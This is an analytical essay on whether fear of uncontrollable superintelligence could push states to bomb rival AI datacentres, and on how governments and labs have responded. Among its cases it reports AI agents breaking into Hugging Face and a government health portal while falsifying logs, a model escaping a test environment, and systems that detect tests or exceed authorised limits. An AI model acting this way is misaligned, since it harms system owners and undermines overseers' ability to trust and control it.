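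Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, sees this uncertainty as the main danger. She thinks states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before AGI arrives, when they don't know what their rivals can do or intend. A faster and more transparent race could therefore make the world more stable by giving states clearer expectations, and AGI itself might later help governments predict each other's behaviour. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that fast competition is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

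Kreps's argument is strongest where war would result from a mistake. The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side makes a mistake, and a faster shift in power worsens the problem. If both states reached AGI at about the same time, a fast transition might shorten the period of uncertainty without leaving either at the other's mercy. But if only one state was about to reach AGI, transparency would show the other how little time it had left to attack.

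### Racing as an alternative to attack

Fear of dominance also gives a state a reason to build superintelligence itself. In the main example, with no risk of losing control, an evenly matched state that joins the race has a 50 per cent chance of getting 100 and a 50 per cent chance of getting −20, which is worth 40 on average. An even-odds strike is worth 20, even if the fighting does the attacker no damage. The state should prefer racing to striking as long as it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning the race, so it is more likely to consider an attack when it is too far behind to catch up.

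RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered American policy in a hypothetical crisis. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended either countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with other powers. Real leaders would have much more to lose from a mistake than the participants did.

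The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues suggests that countries will have an incentive to accelerate until they can coordinate around a shared understanding of the global risks. That understanding would not sway a state that fears only dominance, because such a state doesn't think its rival's AI will escape control.

A state might also race and strike at the same time, sabotaging its rival to slow it down while continuing its own project. If a successful strike then led to victory, worth 100, instead of a return to mutual restraint, worth 60, the strike in the main example would be worth up to 60 points, not 40. But the victim would now be the one facing defeat. The attacker might promise that it only wanted to restore the balance, but like any rising state, it would struggle to make that promise believable.

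## When fear of a reckless rival could trigger a strike

A government that does not fear conquest may still have a reason to bomb a rival's datacentres. Suppose it is sure that a rival in control of a superintelligence would leave everyone else alone. The government then values the rival's victory as much as mutual restraint, so L and S are both 60, while loss of control is still worth −100. If the government sees an even chance that the rival will lose control, tolerating the project is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20.

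Tolerating the project was also worth −20 in the main example of fear of dominance, so the strike rule gives the same result. With an even chance of success, a strike is worthwhile if carrying it out loses the government fewer than 40 points. A government that trusts its rival's intentions completely can therefore have as much reason to attack as one that expects subjugation.

### When governments disagree about the danger

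The rival's choice, however, depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose control. A racer that was certain to keep control wanted to go on even if both governments agreed on every number, because it valued victory more than peace. A racer that sees an even chance of losing control expects 0 from racing alone and 60 from mutual restraint, so it has its own reason to stop. It also has less reason to break an agreement later, which eases the commitment problem. But a racer that puts the risk at 10 per cent expects 80 from racing, so it will carry on.

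The table gives both sides' calculations for several levels of risk, again with an even chance that the strike works:

| Risk of losing control | A strike is worth any cost below | Racing alone is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 80 |
| 20% | 16 | 60 |
| 30% | 24 | 40 |
| 50% | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 72 | −80 |

If both governments estimate the same risk, the racer prefers mutual restraint whenever that risk is above 20 per cent. At lower risks it may keep racing, but a strike then makes sense only if the attacker would lose less than 16 points by going to war. An attacker will accept a more damaging war against a determined racer only when the two governments' estimates differ, for instance when the attacker puts the risk at 50 per cent and the racer puts it at 10.

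Evidence can narrow this kind of disagreement. The racer would prefer restraint if its estimate rose above 20 per cent, even if it stayed below 50. Evidence of good safeguards could also calm the other government.

Agreement about the danger would not stop every racer, though. If a racer expects a third country to win with a controlled superintelligence, and values that defeat at 0, its break-even risk may be as high as 50 per cent. It could then accept all the attacker's evidence that the risk is 40 per cent and still go on building.

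The evidence may also take a long time to settle how likely catastrophe is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put it at between 10 and 25 per cent. Even within Amodei's range, the racer in the example would stop at some estimates but not at others.

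Testing the AI might not resolve the matter either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt their behaviour to it. They expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Similarly, if five governments could each bomb a project and each estimated the risk honestly, the most frightened government would decide whether there was a war.

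### The argument for force

The best-known case for using force against reckless projects is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in TIME. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs for a six-month pause. He had not signed it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that nuclear powers in the agreement should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such training runs. He later clarified that he was proposing conventional strikes, not nuclear ones, and that the coalition should carry them out even if the other side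 threatened nuclear retaliation.

He and his colleague Nate Soares developed the underlying argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Scher and colleagues, its thesis is that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, available on the book's website, sets out rules for dealing with violators. Parties to the treaty would presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits was aiming at superintelligence. A state under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. A 15-member council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could order an inspection by majority vote, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. If the council found a violation,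 it could require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military attacks on AI hardware. A party could take them against any state, including one that never signed, on credible evidence that the state was building superintelligence or was about to. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would also have to publish its reasons, seek neither territory nor a change of government, and stop once the threat was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action, but the draft does not require its approval in advance, so a single government could decide to attack and justify the decision later.

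MIRI intends the draft for a world whose leaders have already accepted the danger, and says its staff are not policy experts. Even in such a world, the case for attacking a project would depend on four claims: that the project would probably escape control, that the harm would reach everyone, that no peaceful way to stop the project remained, and that a strike would work.

### Would the project escape control?

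MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. One reason Scher and colleagues give is that an automated training process shapes an AI's behaviour by setting billions or trillions of numbers, rather than a programmer writing code line by line, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the system a particular goal. Another is that developers cannot reliably stop today's models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes, which ought to be much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

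But failures in today's systems don't show how likely a future system is to escape. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and they don't fully defend their own view that developers are not on track to solve alignment. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance would be unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

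This is a better argument for restraint than for war. A state loses much less by giving up its own project than by bombing someone else's, and at a 10 per cent risk the strike in the table is worth only 8 points. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought almost everyone would call its proposals deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent and support them if it were 50 per cent or more. In the EA Forum's discussion of the article, a commenter who put the risk below 20 per cent called bombing Chinese datacentres suicidal.

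A defender of force can answer that −100 is far too mild a value for extinction. If the value is −10,000, a strike against a 10 per cent risk is justified as long as it loses fewer than 503 points, and even a 1 per cent risk justifies losing 50. Yudkowsky ranks preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, presumably because a nuclear war would leave survivors. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own policy would cause a nuclear war.

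The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's argument if the probabilities are sound, but such small probabilities are mostly guesses. A government that considered a catastrophe bad enough could justify almost any war by guessing that the catastrophe had a 1 per cent chance of happening. It would also have to consider the risk that the war itself would escalate out of control. Another commenter on the EA Forum argued that people who know their estimates differ greatly from those of other experts should be wary of taking extreme action based on them. He granted that advising a government is different, because the government will also hear from the other experts.

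### Would the harm reach everyone?

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and even wars that AI provoked, but they see an AI that could permanently disempower people as a different kind of danger. It might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal. A datacentre in one country would then threaten every other country. MIRI's draft treaty treats an attack on such a datacentre as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.

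One objection is that an AI could escape its makers without being powerful enough to hurt anyone far away. Other countries might disconnect their networks and contain it. If a government thinks only half of escapes would reach it, the risk it faces falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the strike is worth at most 20 points instead of 40.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligence. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its source code, with engineering instructions, to governments with little to lose. A system barely better than its designers might not be able to do any of this, so how far the harm would spread depends on how capable the AI was when it escaped.

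The legal argument is weaker. Article 51 recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and an unfinished AI project is not an armed attack. A state that had never signed MIRI's treaty could reasonably regard the destruction of its datacentre as aggression, and the treaty's promise not to retaliate would not bind it.

### Would peaceful means run out?

The advocates of force all want governments to try other means first. In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares called for the United States, China and other countries to stop superintelligence together. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's proposed agreement, describes it as a defensive military coalition and compares it with alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues expect such a coalition to bring in most other countries by offering them security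 and access to permitted AI, or by imposing sanctions if necessary.

Peaceful means would probably be enough to stop a reckless project in a small country, since a country that depended on imported chips could hardly defy America and China together for long. A reckless project in America or China would be harder to stop, because neither country could join a united front against itself. Scher and colleagues also admit that in 2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt.

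Peaceful means also take time. Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would leave time for inspections and sanctions. But if Abecassis is right, a state could use its five days to answer a complaint and complete the recursion before anyone had imposed a sanction. The draft treaty's exception for emergencies would then cover the cases that matter most, and the "last resort" requirement would have little effect.

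### Would a strike work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states could sabotage today's leading projects. The datacentres are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

These weaknesses may not last. Scher and colleagues think large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but might once governments understand the stakes. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, but if it does, bombing large datacentres will become a less reliable way to stop anyone.

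MIRI's precedents for Protective Actions include Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and neither did Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. Iran's case also suggests that force may have to be repeated, since Israel and the United States still thought the programme worth bombing 15 years after Stuxnet. Even a successful strike on an AI project might only delay it. The delay would be valuable if researchers used it to make AI controllable or diplomats used it to reach an agreement.

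A strike would also have to stop more than one project. If three companies were equally reckless, destroying one company's datacentre would barely reduce the danger.

### Friends, bystanders and a deadline

A racer's good intentions don't ease this fear, so a state could find even an ally's project intolerable. It would still be very unlikely to bomb the project, because it would lose its protector and people could die in the fighting.

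This fear also increases the number of countries that might attack. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the United States and China are well ahead of the other seven in AI. A government without an AI project may have no hope of dominating anyone and still fear an uncontrolled superintelligence as much as the racer's nearest competitor does. It has no datacentres to lose in retaliation and no project it can offer to halt in exchange for a halt elsewhere.

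Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, or another nation with a weak AI programme, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Stealing a model would not help a government that feared only loss of control, because the copy would be no safer than the original. Joining the race would not help it either, though it might help a government that feared a rival's dominance. If argument and sabotage failed, a government that feared only loss of control would have to choose between accepting the risk and going to war.

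A strike would also have a deadline. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it reached superintelligence. A human conqueror might negotiate after winning, but an escaped superintelligence might have no reason to. Nobody could confidently predict when the deadline would arrive. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the key thresholds might not be obvious, so a lab could cross one without realising it.

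Suppose a strike carries a penalty of 30 points, and a test due next month will reveal whether the true risk is 10 or 90 per cent; the two look equally likely. Striking now is worth −10. A government that waits for the test can tolerate the project if the risk is 10 per cent, which is worth 44, and strike if it is 90 per cent, which is worth −42. Waiting is therefore worth 1 on average if the result arrives before the project finishes. If the project finishes first, the government faces the original gamble, worth −20. Waiting is better than striking now as long as the chance of the project finishing first is below about 52 per cent.

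A deadline therefore makes an immediate strike sensible only if the government expects little good evidence from waiting, or thinks the AI could escape within days. Both conditions are more likely if the racer hides its work.

### How a strike could backfire

A failed attack could make the project more dangerous. Its leaders might expect another raid and skip safety tests to finish sooner. If this raised the risk of losing control from 50 to 70 per cent, the value of living with the project after a failed strike would fall from −20 to −52. The strike would then be worthwhile only if the attacker's losses from launching it were below 24 points, down from 40. If it had only a one-in-four chance of working, it would do more harm than good even if the attacker lost nothing by launching it.

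This is a particular problem for a government that fears loss of control, because a disorganised project is more likely to have an accident. A government that feared only dominance might be content to leave its rival's project damaged and disorganised, since it would then be less likely to produce an obedient superintelligence.

A strike could also scatter the project. Bombs destroy chips, but copies of the AI may survive on other machines, and the engineers may move to smaller, hidden sites. Scher and colleagues would require international monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That hardware could fit in an ordinary office building. Their proposed agreement depends on finding such clusters, so an attack that drove developers into hiding could make a later agreement harder to enforce.

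The victim might well misunderstand the attack. A government that believes the risk is 10 per cent will struggle to believe that anyone bombed it for safety's sake, and may conclude that the attacker wants to win the race. It would then fear the attacker's dominance, and would accept a greater risk of losing control to finish first. MIRI's draft would have the attacker publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, but an attacker seeking dominance could publish the same statement. The victim would have more reason to believe an attacker that had already shut down its own superintelligence project. Yudkowsky argues similarly about diplomacy that if America starts the ban, China must be able to see that America is not seeking an advantage.

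Poor intelligence would add to these dangers, because a government might bomb a careful project whose safeguards it could not see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such mistakes make conflict more likely, but they blame the race for superintelligence rather than their deterrence proposal.

### The break-ins of 2026

Governments have already had to deal with AI agents that broke into other people's computers, though not yet with an AI that nobody could stop. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models penetrated the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by Voice of America. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had opened non-public files.

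The known responses were peaceful. Australia made its breach public, and there are no reports that any government threatened an American datacentre over either incident. OpenAI paused some of its work. After a summit in late September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents.

The falsified logs suggest that AI systems may conceal behaviour their developers did not intend, but people regained control after both break-ins. The peaceful responses are poor evidence of whether governments would ever use force. The Australian breach exposed files, and nobody had reason to think it threatened human survival, so even a government ready to fight over a runaway superintelligence would have responded in much the same way. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence, so attacking an American datacentre would have made no sense,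 whatever the estimated risk.

A similar breach between rivals could be far more dangerous. If a Chinese AI agent shut down American hospitals during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might call it an accident, but Washington would have to decide while people were dying whether to believe that. Even if American officials believed it, they might fear that the next accident would be worse and want to destroy the Chinese project to prevent it.

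In a RAND wargame described in the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12*, players acted as American officials during a cyberattack that crippled infrastructure and killed dozens of people. They suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and each suspect called for a different response. When intelligence agencies concluded after a week that the attacker was an AI spreading by itself, the players turned from retaliation to containment and were willing to work even with rivals. Real officials might not have a week to identify the attacker. The players also learned what it was after the AI had already escaped, when there was no government to punish. If they had discovered a rival's project shortly before the AI escaped, they would have had a target and a reason to strike it quickly.

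## Does fear of uncontrollable AI restrain a state's own project?

A government that fears an escaped superintelligence enough to consider bombing a rival's datacentre could reduce the danger much more safely by not building one itself. An AI that escaped from its own engineers would be just as dangerous as one that escaped abroad. If fear of losing control were strong, it should therefore show in how governments treat their own projects. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, made a similar point by imagining Xi Jinping's answer to an American request to slow down. Xi tells Donald Trump that if he is worried about his AI spinning out of control, he should do something about it.

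### Why a frightened state might keep building

Some governments may not fear losing control of AI. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatened human existence as "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). If he meant it, this fear could not have restrained him. But a government that does believe in the danger can also find reasons to continue its own project.

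A state may think its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own project a 10 per cent chance of escaping control and the rival's a 50 per cent chance. On the payoffs used earlier, it would do better to keep building, and it might also consider a strike on the rival. Doing both would be consistent if the state believed both estimates.

An article on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, came close to this view in July. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI runs out of control?"), treated loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on America's market-led approach, which pays too little attention to safety, and did not consider whether a Chinese company might have a similar accident. In August one had a smaller one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot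 AI, got past the barriers of an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Mint's *Can AI replicate, grow powerful and become a threat to human race?*

American officials would have trouble making the same argument, because some of their country's own engineers contradict it. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a post reproduced in Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026) that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay of 6 September that no laboratory had really solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such advanced systems, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报*, 2026).

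A government may also think that stopping alone would leave the danger in place. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't.

The claim that America can't slow down alone could rest on the fear that China's AI might escape human control anyway, or on the fear that it might stay under control and let China dominate. If the worry is escape, stopping alone still reduces the risk. If two projects each had an independent 30 per cent chance of an escape, the chance of at least one would be 51 per cent. Stopping one project would lower it to 30 per cent.

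An American pause might even slow China. American officials accuse several Chinese companies of "industrial scale" distillation, or training a model to copy the behaviour of a more capable one. Beijing calls the accusation unfounded, but if it is true, Chinese companies would have less to copy once the American ones stopped. The argument Thompson hears is therefore much stronger as a claim about losing to China than as a claim about AI escaping human control.

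Fear of defeat can also openly override fear of losing control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that if China gained a decisive advantage in AI, America might lose its economic and military dominance and, in some people's view, liberal democracy as well. A government that considers defeat that bad will accept a large risk to avoid it. But this is a better reason to refuse a halt than to refuse ordinary precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would change America's position so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt.

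Finally, a government may want restraint but be unable to impose it on its companies. In America, companies decide how fast to train their models, and officials might need a new law to stop them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a government lacks the power or the will. According to *AI #196*, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of the chipmaker Nvidia after Huang resigned and the market fell. A president with that much influence over the industry could at least ask AI companies to slow down.

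### What the companies did

Companies face the same choice on a smaller scale, and they have left a fuller record than governments. Many of their leaders seem to be afraid but are building AI anyway. According to The Tribune's *TechTonic*, Anthropic's head of alignment said that many executives privately put the chance of a catastrophe within this decade above 10 per cent.

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That wording covers American competitors such as OpenAI as well as Chinese ones.

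There is a sensible reason for such a condition, since a careful company that stopped alone might hand the lead to a careless one. But it works only for a company that is well ahead, and even then a pause could not last much longer than the lead. If three companies were level and all adopted the condition, none would pause. It would also give the least protection in a close race, when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that teams aware of their rivals' progress will skimp on safety.

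Six months later, two companies paused some of their work anyway, in response to break-ins by their own AI agents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August.

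OpenAI paused again in September after further misbehaviour, and this time it said it would stop all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. It would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

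These decisions are the best evidence that fear of losing control can restrain anyone. They delayed valuable products, and OpenAI made resuming conditional on its own safeguards, not on what Chinese or American rivals were doing. But they were pauses for repairs, not decisions to build less capable systems. By late November OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as thezvi noted. If these models stay within their limits, the repairs worked, but OpenAI is still trying to build more capable systems.

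In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report how fast a company is moving and whether it follows its own rules, but their presence does not slow it down.

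According to a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, Amodei made a bigger promise, to slow Anthropic's work on its most advanced models to better understand the risks. He indicated that Washington would need to organise an international effort, amid concern that Chinese companies might press ahead while American ones slowed. He also repeated his call for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He would therefore restrain both countries' projects, in China's case partly by limiting its access to chips.

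The promised slowdown is hard to see in what followed. In October, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic's research and found that progress was about twice as fast as before, with roughly 80 per cent of that coming from AI, according to the notes to Shapira's podcast *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked Anthropic in a post, "Do you want to pace or not?" One month may be too soon to judge a promise, and faster research could include faster safety research. But if the research keeps speeding up, the company has probably not begun to slow down.

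Part of the difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure the pace of AI development. In November OpenAI published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures too and proposed using them to set a pace. This would make a joint slowdown easier to check, though perplexity covers only one stage of training.

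Holding models back from the public is a weaker form of restraint than slowing their development. On 24 November Axios reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too risky ever to release, according to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*. One researcher feared that if companies kept making models much cleverer than people, the models would be able to deceive their developers. Such a model would also be dangerous inside the company, so developers would need to exercise restraint before training it.

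### What Washington said

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that America was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details, and complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. By the next day, he had rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

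Trump also argued that winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). This could be true if the winner used its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed in *Situational Awareness*, but Trump didn't say how far ahead America would need to be before it could slow down.

On 24 September, before talks with Xi in Washington, Trump said that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", which he described as China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later he said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026).

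By November he had become a little more cautious. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but warned that it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In the same speech he promised to oppose regulation that would stifle it, though reports differ on what kind he meant. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing any "robust" regulation, while The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* gives the word as "globalist", which would leave room for strict American rules.

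The following day, after meeting Xi, Trump told reporters that the two of them "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), collects this and other remarks from the trip, including Trump's comment that superintelligence "may be too super". Neither remark dismisses the danger as a hoax.

However, the one specific guardrail from the talks does not address an AI that escapes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a rule would reduce the danger of an accidental war, but requiring an officer to approve every missile launch would not stop a company's AI from copying itself onto other people's computers.

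At home, the US government has mostly asked companies for promises. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Its reported terms don't limit how powerful a model a company may build. Some members of Congress want much more. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and not to wait until 2027.

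### Chips for them, promises at home

The United States has been much more willing to restrain China's project than its own. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and prosecutors have pursued people suspected of smuggling them. Shortly before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that use American-designed chips in other countries. The rule would require datacentre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences. The United States was meanwhile relying on a voluntary accord for the companies building the most advanced AI at home.

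The official reason for the chip controls is national security. The Straits Times reports that they aim partly to keep the most advanced American chips from the Chinese armed forces, which might gain a battlefield advantage from them. Under the obedience test, this counts as fear of dominance, or at least of a stronger rival army. If Chinese AI were certain to follow orders, it would be more useful to Chinese generals, and Washington would have more reason to withhold the chips.

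The US response to Kimi K3 provides a small test of which fear matters more. The model nearly matched the best American ones and had also broken out of a British test environment. A White House official publicly accused its developer, Moonshot, of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. That accusation was about how China had caught up. An official who mainly feared losing control might have been expected to complain at least as loudly about the escape.

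One safety argument for the unequal treatment is that America can slow down without losing if controls keep China well behind. Amodei's two requests fit together in roughly this way. But Washington has adopted only the controls on China and rejected the request to restrain America. On their own, the controls make America more likely to win without making its AI any easier to control.

Even the restraint on China has exceptions. In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would approve licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, a decision that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision, arguing that the critics' concerns depended on superintelligence being close and that AI progress seemed to have reached a plateau. Progress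 in 2026 has been much too fast to call a plateau, yet Washington still allows some H200 sales under licence, which suggests that neither fear decides its policy.

### What Beijing said

Chinese officials have written about loss of control for longer and more plainly than American officials. A safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power. A later version added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". Officials have also begun work on guidelines for AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some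 of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

None of this is a call to slow down. In the July article, Zhong in effect accepted the American researchers' fear but rejected their remedy. Zhong insisted that AI should still be developed and used, and that governance should speed up alongside development, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. This approach assumes that warnings will come early enough for people to act on them.

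When Amodei asked for a slower pace in an essay, Beijing called it "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition". Beijing may have had reason to be suspicious, since the essay also asked Washington to deny China chips. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own essay on the dangers of AI. He worried mainly about what people could do with it, first that deepfakes and influence campaigns could destabilise society, and then cyberattacks. He did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

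*Qiushi* itself used stronger language in November, four days before Trump's remark about joint guardrails. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Like Zhong's article, the warning did not call for slowing down.

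The warning was still a change of tone. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), published in June in a sister journal of *Qiushi*, Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) had dismissed panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang described AI as a tool of production with no will of its own. Yang may have been responding to worry about jobs as much as about survival, so the contrast with November is suggestive at best.

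Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development came first and that fears should not hold it back. But he would restrict systems that might exceed the limits set by their designers or change their own goals, the Russian site sia.ru reported in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*.

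That exception could be large. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A system that trains its own successor is an obvious candidate for one that might change its goals. If Beijing applied Gao's exception to Zhipu, it would be limiting its own frontier development for fear of losing control, but there is no sign that it has done so.

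### Early signs or cheap words?

Neither government is publicly known to have stopped, capped or delayed a frontier project of its own because it feared losing control of it. The public record could be incomplete, since it would not include a secret order, and a deliberate Chinese slowdown might be hard to distinguish from the effects of a chip shortage, which Yang lists among the country's main weaknesses. But the leading laboratories' statements and known conduct give little reason to suspect a hidden halt.

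The recent statements may still be the beginning of a change. Governments usually talk about a danger before they spend money on it, and both governments moved in the same direction this autumn. Trump went from "a hoax" to "joint guardrails" in only about two months. In China, an article in the Party's main theory journal makes it safer for officials and researchers to raise the subject, and would make a later limit easier to explain.

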